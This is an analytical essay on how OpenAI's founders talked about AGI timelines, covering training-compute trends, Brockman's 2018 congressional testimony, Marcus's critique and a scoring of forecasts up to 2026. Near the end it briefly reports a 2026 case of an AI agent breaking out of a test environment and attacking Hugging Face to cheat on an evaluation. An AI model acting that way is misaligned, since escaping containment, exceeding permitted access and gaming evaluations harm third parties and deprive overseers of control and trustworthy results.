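The company's limit is roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. The government's limit is 1 per cent of national output, about what the Manhattan Project cost at its peak. Carey added three to four years in case new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper, and concluded that the trend could last ten years at most, unless AI made the economy grow tenfold a year. When Brockman told a House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years, Carey called it "a bold prediction".

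These were upper limits, and Carey said the trend might stop sooner, which it did. GPT-3, the model trained with the most compute in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, by a count that Sevilla and colleagues cite. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold over the same period. One estimate puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million, thousands of times less than Carey thought a company could afford. The trend stopped because companies were not willing to spend enough to sustain it, and the 2018 analysis had identified willingness to spend as the main cause of the growth.

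### Eighteen years of a human brain

Carey also asked what the trend would pass on its way up. Suppose an AI learned as efficiently as a person, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge. It might then need as much compute as a simulation of a human brain over the eighteen years it takes to grow up. Published estimates of what such a simulation needs had a median of 10^18 operations a second, or 1,000 petaflop/s:

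1,000 petaflop/s × 365 days × 18 ≈ 6.6 million petaflop/s-days

The trend would reach that amount from AlphaGo Zero within three and a half years. But estimates of the computing needed to simulate a brain ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, depending on how much of the brain's chemistry the simulation includes. Over eighteen years, the lowest estimate comes to 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, and the highest to 66 trillion, which the trend would not reach before training became unaffordable. Altman's 2015 footnote implies about 3,300 petaflop/s-days, if each signal between neurons counts as one operation. AlphaGo Zero had used more than half of that to learn a single board game.

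Carey allowed for the possibility that an AI would learn more slowly than a person. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed the best human players, which is nearly 300 years of play at an hour a game. Simulating a brain for that long would require the trend to continue for another 14 months. Simulating the evolution of every nervous system on Earth would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, far more than the trend could reach.

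He guessed that AGI would be easier than re-running evolution, and that it might come before or after the 300-year mark. He also offered a rule of thumb that needs no neuroscience. By his count, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were about six years apart on the trend. Anyone who thought AGI was further beyond AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was beyond AlexNet should expect it to be more than six years away. This gives a rough date, but one that depends entirely on the reader's general impression of those gaps.

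### A slower trend in more data

Sevilla and colleagues repeated the measurement with 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. The later rate is about fourfold growth a year, compared with the more than tenfold that Amodei and Hernandez had found.

The two studies roughly agree about the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero. For that period alone, Sevilla and colleagues' data gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95 per cent range of 2.8 to 6.2. So the 2018 figure was about right for the years it covered, but training compute didn't keep growing at that rate.

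A single trend may have slowed down after 2017, but Sevilla and colleagues thought it more likely that in late 2015 a few rich companies began to train models about 100 times larger than everybody else's, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. In that case, ordinary systems kept growing at their usual pace, and a line drawn through both kinds is too steep. Suppose ordinary systems double in size every six months, and after five years someone builds one that is 100 times larger than the rest. The increase from the first ordinary system to this one is 2^10 × 100, or about 100,000-fold, which looks like a doubling every 3.6 months. But the 100-fold jump happens only once, and anyone who extrapolates the line assumes that it will keep happening.

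Their data fit this account fairly well. The training compute of ordinary systems doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after it, while that of the giants doubled about every ten months between late 2015 and 2022. But only 16 to 32 systems count as giants, depending on where one draws the line. Sevilla and colleagues first drew it by eye, and admitted they weren't confident in the distinction. They also suggested other reasons for the giants' slow growth, such as the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the difficulty of running one model on thousands of chips.

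On either account, AlphaGo Zero's position in the series affects how fast growth appears. It was near the end of the 2018 chart, which made the trend line steeper. If the chart begins in 2016, AlphaGo Zero is near the start and makes the later growth look slow.

### Where tenfold growth would have led

If the largest run had grown exactly tenfold a year after AlphaGo Zero, then by 2026 it would have reached

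1,860 × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 trillion petaflop/s-days ≈ 1.6 × 10^32 operations

Even with hardware prices falling tenfold every four years, a training run that cost $10 million in 2017 would by then cost $56 trillion, nearly twice what the United States produces in a year.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. The extrapolation for July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, is 32,000 times as high. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a New York Times count of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. That is at most 12 million petaflop/s-days, and the extrapolation for 2026 is about 160,000 times as high.

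Slower trends from the same starting point do better:

| Growth after 2017 | Increase in nine years | Largest run in 2026, in petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 23-fold | 42,000 |
| Doubling every ten months | 1,800-fold | 3.3 million |
| Doubling every six months | 260,000-fold | 490 million |
| Tenfold a year | A billion-fold | 1.9 trillion |

The ten-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for the largest models is by far the closest. A six-month doubling time gives too high a figure, largely because AlphaGo Zero used so much compute that no other system matched it for years.

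Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The compute used in the largest training run grew about 2,000-fold in the 61 months from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4, compared with 300,000-fold in the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

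Carefully chosen endpoints can still give a growth rate close to the old one. Parekh gives the growth from OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, to GPT-6 Astra as fifty million-fold in eight years, which is about ninefold a year. But the first GPT used only 0.2 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had used about 9,000 times as much the year before. Most of that growth therefore only brought OpenAI's language models up to the amount of compute DeepMind had already used on Go.

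Recent training runs have also roughly reached Carey's milestone of 6.6 million petaflop/s-days. Grok 4 used slightly less compute than that and GPT-6 Astra probably used more, about four years later than the 2018 trend implied. His condition that AI learn as efficiently as a person still applies, and by eighteen people have read only a tiny fraction as much text as these models.

As in 2018, most of the increase in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much AI chip performance each year, which together would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year. It also attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs. Companies that want new models regularly can't keep lengthening their runs, so growth may slow after 2027 unless they add chips faster to compensate.

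### Chips sold are a different measure

Epoch AI also publishes a growth rate for the combined power of all the AI chips sold each quarter, which is easy to confuse with this one. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that this rate has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Those chips do every kind of AI work, including running finished models for users. Amodei and Hernandez deliberately set such totals aside, so the 2.5-fold figure doesn't test their trend.

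The two rates constrain each other over the long term. If the computing used by the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. If that share started at 1 per cent of all AI computing, it would reach 100 per cent in less than seven years.

### How well compute tracks ability

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. The largest models may have used more, but some of the best models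 of 2026 took less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, which was about a year older.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have instead begun to compare pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability, because the company had improved the later stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error.

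Compute per model was reasonable to measure in 2018, when papers gave enough detail to estimate it and researchers would confirm the estimates. But a forecaster who uses it to predict when AGI will arrive also needs to know how much compute AGI will take, and better algorithms keep lowering that amount. Amodei and Hernandez listed algorithms first among the causes of progress but left them out of the chart because they were hard to track.

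## The case that AGI might be near, June to November 2018

On 26 June 2018, the month after OpenAI published its compute analysis, Brockman presented its figures to two subcommittees of the House science committee. He told them that AGI, as the Charter defines it, "might actually be in reach sooner than commonly expected", but he did not name a year.

### What the subcommittees heard

Two other speakers had just expressed the common expectation that AGI was at least decades away. Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican chairing the hearing, opened it by saying that "we are decades away" from AGI, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and studies for Congress, thought general AI "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades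 if at all". He meant a system at least as intelligent as people, which may be a higher bar than outperforming them at most paid work.

Brockman built his case on data, computing power and algorithms. He said newer systems needed less hand-labelled data, and one of OpenAI's networks had learned by reading 7,000 books. Training compute had been doubling every three and a half months, and he expected that to continue for five more years on proven hardware. He compared this growth to a phone battery's life increasing from one day to 800 years, and then to 100 million years after five more years. The arithmetic holds, since 300,000 days is about 820 years and five more years of doubling at that rate would multiply it by about 145,000. He said nobody knew whether all this computing power and some better algorithms would be enough for AGI, but "we can't confidently rule it out".

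Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked why Brockman's view differed from the GAO's and whether the GAO had missed something. Brockman said he didn't know the GAO's report well enough to comment. He returned to the growth in computing, but stated his claim more carefully than in his opening remarks. The growth "doesn't mean that it's going to happen soon", he said of AGI. "It means that we can't rule it out." While hardware kept improving so fast, the field would be "in a fog".

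Persons replied that many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about the pace, partly because it is hard to mimic human intelligence when nobody has really defined or understood it. But if intelligence is so poorly understood, people have no more reason to be confident that AGI is decades away than that it is near.

Nobody asked the third witness, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, when AGI might arrive. She called AI a "nascent" science with "a long, long way to go" before it realised its full potential to help people, and suggested that it might still be in its pre-Newtonian days. She probably thought AGI was distant, though she was speaking about research funding and education, and a science with a long way to go can still advance quickly. Her "doomsday scenario" was to wake up in twenty years and find that the people who lead and build technology still lacked diversity.

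Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked how seriously to take the worst cases. Brockman answered that thinking about AGI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s, except that the next sixty years of change might happen much faster. He listed malicious users, unsafe design and owners with bad values as real risks. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he called rapid change the "core danger" because society could end up somewhere undesirable before noticing where it was going. He didn't raise human extinction.

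Brockman also told the members that he didn't think "we have much ability to change the timeline". OpenAI's own analysis gives reason to doubt this. It had found that training compute grew mainly because companies were willing to buy more chips, and a government can influence what companies buy. When Jerry McNerney of California asked whether AI needed an agency of its own, Brockman said existing ones would be enough, though Altman had written in 2015 that the United States would need a new one.

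The day before the hearing, VentureBeat had asked Brockman how far away human-level intelligence was. He replied that the framing of the question "isn't quite right", discussed data, compute and algorithms, and said the uncertainty would last until the field stopped changing so rapidly. At the Senate in 2016, he had answered the same question with a range of ten to a hundred years. By 2018 he may no longer have trusted the lower end of that range, but he didn't say so.

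### "Near-term", without a number

Brockman presented the argument at an AI conference in San Francisco on 6 September. His abstract, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (Brockman, 2018), attributes OpenAI's recent results in robotics, *Dota 2* and language to "simple ideas coupled with large amounts of computation". It includes the doubling period but no date for AGI. Another of his talks that autumn was titled *Can we rule out near-term AGI?*, a question he had answered in June with a no.

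Sutskever went a little further at the AI Frontiers Conference on 9 November. Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018) reports him saying that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". He asked researchers to start work on the risks, and named three: wrong goals, malicious use and runaway economic growth. Brockman had given Congress the same three, and both men later repeated them in *The OpenAI Mission*.

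Neither Brockman nor Sutskever said how many years "near-term" meant in the testimony, the interview, the abstract or the remarks that Synced reported. Brockman's five-year figure was for the growth in computing. Sutskever came closest to a number early in 2019, in Voices in AI's *Episode 85*, where he said of machines smarter than people, "some number of years, something [like] tens of years, it's unknown". If he also thought near-term AGI was a serious possibility, he was allowing for a very wide range.

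*Superforecasting*, in a passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten, explains that forecasters often leave out the time frame because everyone present has roughly the same one in mind, and that years later nobody can agree on what it was. Sutskever's period ended in November 2023 if he meant five years, and will end in November 2028 if he meant ten.

### The argument and its weak points

Brockman and Sutskever never set the case out formally, but it comes to this:

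1. Neural networks have improved steadily since 2012 on many kinds of task.
2. Much of the improvement comes from more computing power.
3. The computing power used in training will keep growing fast for several years.
4. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, or whether existing methods could reach it at all.
5. So nobody can rule out AGI in the near term.

For the first premise, Sutskever showed that the error rate on ImageNet had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.1 per cent in 2016. On an English-to-French test, the usual machine translation score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018. Both gains are large, but the ImageNet series starts before neural networks became the standard method, so it includes a one-off gain from the switch, and an error rate of 3 per cent has little room left to fall. François Chollet, a deep learning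 researcher at Google, had written in December 2017 that vision and speech were already in "diminishing returns territory".

A defender could answer that progress had moved on to harder tasks, such as *Dota 2*. In his written testimony, Brockman listed the five-against-five version among the games in which AI could "rival the top human players", though elsewhere in the same document he put OpenAI's program at semi-professional level. The premise is true of the tasks people measured, but it is little evidence about other tasks, and no scale converts a score on photographs, a translation score or a rank in a video game into a distance from AGI.

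The *Dota* program, OpenAI Five, was also Brockman's best evidence for the second premise. It ran on about 10,000 machines and played 180 years of games against itself every day. A top professional has played at least 12,000 hours, or about sixteen months without a break, so the program played about 130 times that much each day. Computing power can evidently make up for slow learning when a computer can generate the experience. But Brockman's examples of the work an AGI would do included starting a company, and a simulator can't show whether real customers would have bought the company's product.

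The network trained on 7,000 books avoided this difficulty, because text on every subject already exists. But in June 2018 it was one small model. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who had used neural networks as a particle physicist in the 1990s, supported the premise from experience. He told the hearing that the algorithms were "not so different" from his, while the difference in computing power was "breathtaking".

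Brockman gave two versions of the third premise. In speech, he expected the trend to last five more years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, that implies a training run of about 270 million petaflop/s-days by mid-2023. Grok 4 used about a fiftieth of that two years later. By Carey's estimates, a technology company would run out of money before the five years were up unless chips got much cheaper. Brockman was counting on new chips, and wrote that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups that made them. In writing, he also expected the trend to continue, but he applied the five years only to the weaker claim that current technology "allows for substantial increases in compute each year", which would be true even if nobody paid for those increases.

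The fourth premise carries most of the weight, since ignorance alone is enough to stop anyone ruling AGI out. What the compute trend adds is a reason to raise the probability. Suppose someone in 2018 gives a 20 per cent chance that existing methods would produce AGI with enough computing power. The amount needed could lie anywhere from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days to Carey's minimum for re-running evolution, 3 × 10^21, which is a span of 18.2 factors of ten. If each factor of ten is equally likely, five years of the trend, which cover 5.2 of them, give

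0.2 × 5.2 / 18.2 ≈ 5.7%

If compute doubled only every two years, as under Moore's law, it would grow by 0.75 orders of magnitude in five years, and the chance of AGI in that time would be 0.8 per cent. The faster trend therefore makes AGI within five years about seven times as likely, but it is no evidence for the starting estimate of 20 per cent. Someone who starts from 1 per cent ends with about 0.3 per cent, and also can't rule out AGI within five years.

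### Marcus and the even numbers

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had founded an AI start-up and sold it to Uber, gave reasons for starting with a low estimate of the chance that AGI was near. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of the method and traced many of them to the tendency of neural networks to do well on cases close to their training examples and break down on cases further away.

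Marcus's simplest evidence was an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to repeat a number written in binary, using only even numbers. They learned to repeat even numbers, including some that weren't in the training set, but failed on odd ones. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would return 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training examples never required a final 1. He tried more units and more layers, and neither helped.

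If AGI depends on handling unfamiliar situations, this is a serious problem for the second premise, because a bigger computer trained on the same even numbers will make the same mistake. Marcus argued that newer and larger networks still had the problem. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages that sixteen programs had to answer questions about, the programs' average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent. A later DeepMind program that could play the Atari game *Breakout* failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.

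Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) collected the replies, which came within days. Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine learning researcher, objected that deep learning builds internal representations as well as matching inputs to outputs, and that it translates better than any older, rule-based AI. LeCun suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which needs labelled examples, and said he had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. Dietterich's point about translation was fair, but a method can beat all its rivals and still be unable to reach AGI. LeCun's distinction mattered more, because the model Brockman described to Congress learned from unlabelled books. However, Marcus had considered learning without labels, and thought it useful but not a solution to the underlying problem.

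A better reply starts from a concession in Marcus's own paper, that with infinite data and infinite computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". Fixing the copying network doesn't take infinite data, only some odd numbers among its training examples. If a network trains on text about nearly everything, few useful questions will be far from all of its examples, though in 2018 this was still a hope. Marcus offered questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had even tried to tackle them with deep learning. Language models now answer such questions easily, so he underestimated how far the method could go.

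Marcus was closer to OpenAI's view than the quarrel suggests. In Synced's *AI Hasn't Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019), he described deep learning as a good tool that was "not sufficient in itself". Sutskever told Voices in AI that "important missing pieces exist", though he expected deep learning to remain in use until people built general intelligence. They disagreed about how fundamental the missing pieces were, and neither could say how long it would take to find them. Marcus told Synced that a "foundational change" in AI was possible during 2019, though he didn't expect one. His objections are reasons to think near-term AGI less likely, but not to rule it out.

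### From "can't rule it out" to "likely"

*Thoughts on short timelines*, a blog post from late 2018, argues against giving AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and puts the chance at no more than 1 or 2 per cent. One later commenter put it at 20 per cent or more, using a slightly different definition. The last row below is invented.

| Chance of AGI within ten years | Who holds it | Can they rule it out? | Do they think it likely? |
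|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2% | *Thoughts on short timelines* | No | No |
| 10% | The people it argues against | No | No |
| 20% or more | A commenter | No | Not necessarily |
| 60% | An invented optimist | No | Yes |

All four can accept Brockman's sentence, so a listener can learn almost nothing from it about which of them he agreed with. Sutskever's "serious possibility" is stronger, but people have used that phrase to mean very different odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts used it about a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, the answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent. By 2026 Brockman was claiming to have a "line of sight" to AGI, according to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have line of sight to AGI*.

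The blog post's best argument is that ignorance alone doesn't justify giving AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within the decade. People often reach 10 per cent by reasoning that they know too little to go lower, but they know equally little about advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe or a collapse of the financial system. If ten such events each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one within the decade would be 65 per cent. With thirty events it would be 96 per cent, and most decades are not that eventful. The post also noted that nothing since AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 had looked like a comparable breakthrough. Another commenter answered with OpenAI's compute study, which is the right kind of answer because it gives a reason to treat AGI differently from the other unknowns.

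### What a small chance can justify

Synced's report on Sutskever's talk quoted Müller, the philosopher who had surveyed experts with Bostrom. Müller said that even a 3 per cent possibility is "entirely sufficient to motivate the research" if the stakes are high enough.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of AGI within ten years, and a 10 per cent chance that AGI would kill everyone if it arrived before the world was prepared. The combined risk is 0.2 per cent, which is an average loss of about 15 million lives from the 2018 population of 7.6 billion. Research that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 150,000 lives on average, and would be cheap at a billion dollars.

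The problem with this argument is that it works for any catastrophe nobody can rule out, so whoever imagines the largest one always wins. To justify preparing, the probability has to rest on some evidence, and the preparation has to have a fair chance of helping. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that preparation could help. He argued that if AGI is a long way off, it will arrive in a world nobody can foresee, so nothing sensible can be said today about its threats. Brockman disputed the premise that AGI is a long way off. Someone who gives it a 5 per cent chance of arriving soon can still want to prepare for that possibility while agreeing with Brooks about the other 95 per cent.

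Preparation has drawbacks besides its cost. Marcus feared that inflated expectations would end in another "AI winter", like the collapse of interest and funding in the 1970s. Repeated warnings about near-term AGI that proved wrong could also make later warnings less credible.

Brockman's requests to Congress were modest enough that most of these objections don't apply to them. He recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution", and wanted governments to measure how fast AI was improving and compare their results with those of other countries. Even if AGI were a century away, such measurements would help with job forecasts, which Persons also thought needed better data. A 2 per cent chance is a much weaker argument for burdensome measures, such as the inspections and enforced pauses that Altman had proposed in 2015. Before supporting those, a legislator would want to know whether Brockman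 meant 2 per cent or 40, but nobody at the hearing asked him.

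## How definite the dates were

A dated claim needs an event, a time, a probability, a person who holds it and an outcome that would show it wrong. Few of the founders' statements have all five. In the table below, "nothing" in the last column means that no outcome would contradict the statement.

| Speaker and date | Event | Time given | Probability | Whose view | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
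| Musk, November 2014 | "Something seriously dangerous" | Five years, ten "at most" | None | His own | No such event by November 2024, unless he meant only a risk |
| Altman, February 2015 | Machine intelligence | Ten or a hundred years | No strong opinion | His own | Nothing |
| Altman, March 2015 | SMI | Decades | "Probably" | His own | Arrival before 2035 |
| OpenAI's launch announcement, December 2015 | Human-level AI | None | None | OpenAI's | Nothing |
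| Altman, December 2015 | AI that surpasses people | A project lasting decades | None | Wired's summary of his view | Very little |
| Karpathy, early 2016 | AGI | "Quite far" | None | His own | AGI within a few years |
| Brockman, November 2016 | General AI | 10 to 100 years | "Could be", or "probably" | His own | Arrival before December 2026, or none by 2116 |
| Musk, June 2017 | AI that beats people at everything | "Closer to 2030 to 2040" | "Probably" | His own | No such AI by 2050, or by 2041 on a strict reading |
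| Altman, December 2017 | People merging with machines, or something surpassing them | 2025 to 2075 | "Most guesses" | Other people's | Nothing, as far as his own view goes |
| Altman, December 2017 | The same | "Sooner than most people think" | "Probably" | His own | Nothing, unless somebody establishes what most people thought |
| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | AGI | "Uncertain" | None | OpenAI's | Nothing |
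| Amodei and Hernandez, May 2018 | Continued growth in training compute | "Several more years" | "Could" | Their own | Nothing |
| Brockman, June 2018 | Training compute doubling every 3.5 months | Five more years | He expected it | His own | Slower growth by mid-2023 |
| Brockman, June 2018 | AGI | "Sooner than commonly expected" | "Might" | His own | Nothing |
| Sutskever, November 2018 | AGI | "Near term" | "Serious possibility" | His own and OpenAI's | Nothing, without a number of years |

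Three forecasts of a machine's arrival, Altman's "decades", Brockman's range and Musk's tweet, give some answer to every question, but they are not equally informative. Musk's may turn out to be wrong, but it is more informative than Brockman's. Someone who knew only that such a machine would arrive within the next hundred years, and treated each year as equally likely, would give Musk's eleven years an 11 per cent chance and Brockman's ninety years a 90 per cent chance. If "probably" means 60 per cent, Musk gave his range more than five times the probability that this person would, and Brockman gave his range a lower probability than this person would.

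Musk named specific years, while Altman and Brockman gave ranges, though Brockman had stopped doing so by 2018. OpenAI gave no dates in its launch announcement or its Charter. Any date in those documents would have had to be acceptable to the whole team, and Musk and Karpathy probably could not have agreed on one.

Altman and Musk were much firmer about danger than about timing. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called SMI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence but could not say whether it would arrive in ten years or a hundred. These positions are consistent, just as an engineer can be sure that a bridge will fail under a heavy enough lorry without knowing when one will cross it. But Altman gave no odds for his ranking, so the firmness was mostly in his tone. In June 2015 he said publicly that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", adding that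 there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, that puts the chance above one half, though he was evidently half joking.

When the founders distrusted distant dates, they usually cited exponential growth. Musk used it to bring the researchers' date forward by twenty or thirty years. Altman first gave it as a reason to avoid a strong opinion, and later as a reason to say "sooner". Brockman used it to argue that nobody could rule AGI out. Each of these conclusions requires a guess about how much progress is still needed, as well as a growth rate, and none of the three men stated that guess.

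### Whether the timelines got shorter

It is hard to tell from the public record alone whether the founders came to expect AGI earlier or only talked about it more. Altman went from "decades" to "sooner than most people think", and Brockman from a range to "sooner than commonly expected", but each could have held the same forecast throughout. Musk's dates moved later, from 2024 at the latest to the 2030s, unless he meant two different events.

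Emails that were private at the time suggest that Sutskever became much more definite about when AGI might arrive. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that computers might also be too slow. In July 2017 he wrote a memo that OpenAI later published during its dispute with Musk. It said that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment could use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected researchers to find that algorithm within two to four more years. On his fastest schedule, AGI would arrive between mid-2021, if somebody already had the algorithm, and mid-2025.

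The memo also contains checkable predictions. Sutskever thought that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020, only the prediction about chatbots was close to coming true.

Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen" within ten years. That April, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported hearing from Altman that the *Dota* program was improving so sharply that people inside OpenAI worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

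Sutskever's memo was partly a request for money, which weakens it as evidence. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and an early date for AGI made that easier to justify. A chance of AGI within ten years is also barely compatible with Brockman's range of 10 to 100 years. Still, the earliest date that Sutskever took seriously had clearly moved, and Brockman's probably had too.

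Altman's case is harder to judge because he allowed from the start that superhuman AI might be ten years away. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his recollection that a decade earlier he and his colleagues talked about superintelligence over lunch but didn't expect to live to see it. Altman was 30 when OpenAI launched, so a normal lifespan would take him past 2060. If he remembers correctly, he has since brought his expected date forward by decades, but his recollection doesn't show how much it had moved by 2018.

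### The statements in December 2026

Whether AGI has arrived depends on how one measures the Charter's "most economically valuable work". The Remote Labor Index, a partial measure, counts how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, about twice as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

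A score of 41.3 per cent is short of "most", and the index covers only work that people can do remotely. If desk work earned 60 per cent of all pay in an economy, and the score held for all desk work, AI could match professionals on about 25 per cent of paid work (0.6 × 41.3). It would need a score of 83 per cent to reach half. The Charter also requires AI to "outperform" humans, which is more than matching them, so by this measure AGI has not arrived.

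The gap may not last long. The odds of a good enough result rose about 27-fold in roughly a year, from 1:39 to about 7:10. If they kept rising at that rate, the score would pass 83 per cent around the middle of 2027. This projection uses only two data points, and the remaining projects may be much harder than the ones AI can already do. AI had not reached that score by 30 November 2026, the lower end of Brockman's range, so his "ten years" held, though possibly by only a few months.

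Musk's 2014 warning was wrong on its most natural reading. The closest event to the escape he described came in July 2026, twenty months after his outer limit. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that an agent broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the firm Info-Tech, pointed out that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. A generous judge might still credit Musk with predicting this kind of event.

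Brockman's five-year forecast for training compute was the most checkable claim any of the founders made to Congress about the future. It was wrong, because growth slowed soon after he made it. His remark about AGI was too vague to be proven wrong, but it can be judged against what others at the hearing thought. The chairwoman and the government's chief witness on the subject both thought AGI was decades away, which means 2038 or later. If AGI arrives well before then, Brockman was right to warn them, whatever odds he had in mind.

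It is too early to score two of the forecasts. Musk's range starts in 2030. Altman said in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "decades away", which would be wrong only if it arrived before 2035. Karpathy's "quite far" has held up reasonably well, since more than ten years have passed.

None of the others can be judged right or wrong as they stand. Neither can the warnings about extinction, though for a different reason. They describe what superhuman machines might do, so humanity's survival so far is not evidence against them.

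### Why so much alarm and so few dates

Uncertainty seems to explain only part of why the founders were vague about dates in public. They didn't know when superhuman AI would arrive, and neither did anyone else. Even the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates many decades apart when the wording of the question changed. In 2015 and early 2016, the founders were mostly about as vague in private as in public, apart from Musk's guesses about DeepMind. But by 2017 and 2018, they were more specific in private. Sutskever gave Musk a schedule in years, and Brockman was telling potential donors about the next ten years, while both men avoided numbers in public.

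Recruiting explains some of the difference. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Brockman had written to Musk in November that the message mainly had to appeal to the research community, or at least to the people OpenAI wanted to hire. Many of these people distrusted confident talk about human-level AI, which may be one reason the announcement is so mild. In person, OpenAI made a bolder pitch, which needed a goal but no date. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), Altman recalls that the pitch was "just come build AGI", and that it worked because the idea was heretical enough to put off 99 per cent of people.

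Donors and investors want to know whether they will live to see a result. Brockman's remark about convincing reputable people comes under the heading "Fundraising". It shows that he was more willing to name a period when he was asking for money, but not that he was exaggerating, since a person who gives AGI a 15 per cent chance within ten years can sincerely say that it "can really happen".

Two biographical accounts from 2025 bear on motive. Keach Hagey, in *The Optimist*, portrays Altman as a deal-maker who loves risk and believes in technological progress almost religiously. If she is right, he could have been both a believer and a salesman. Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI*, argues more critically that OpenAI's mission attracts talent and money, and is vague enough for its leaders to reinterpret as they need to. Her argument fits the Charter well, since it leaves "value-aligned" and "highly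 autonomous" undefined, though vague wording can help a company without anyone having planned it. Her argument fits Altman's posts of early 2015 less well, because he had no laboratory to promote at that point.

The evidence that the founders were cautious with legislators is circumstantial but quite strong. In the January 2018 email, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", and one of his ways to keep it was to give governments advice they could trust. An alarming forecast that failed would have damaged that trust. In the same email he wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", but when a congressman asked him about the worst cases five months later, he did not mention that possibility. Altman had earlier been careful about timing, telling Musk in June 2015 that he would hold back a letter on regulation until their new laboratory was under way.

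Some critics go further and say that talk of doom is marketing, because it makes the product sound very powerful and distracts regulators from present harms with distant disasters. The argument began mostly on the left, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have since made versions of it. If it were right, other technology companies should have copied the message, but most played down the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical and answered "more hysterical", and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped. Altman himself became less gloomy as OpenAI gained customers, and said in 2023 that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct.

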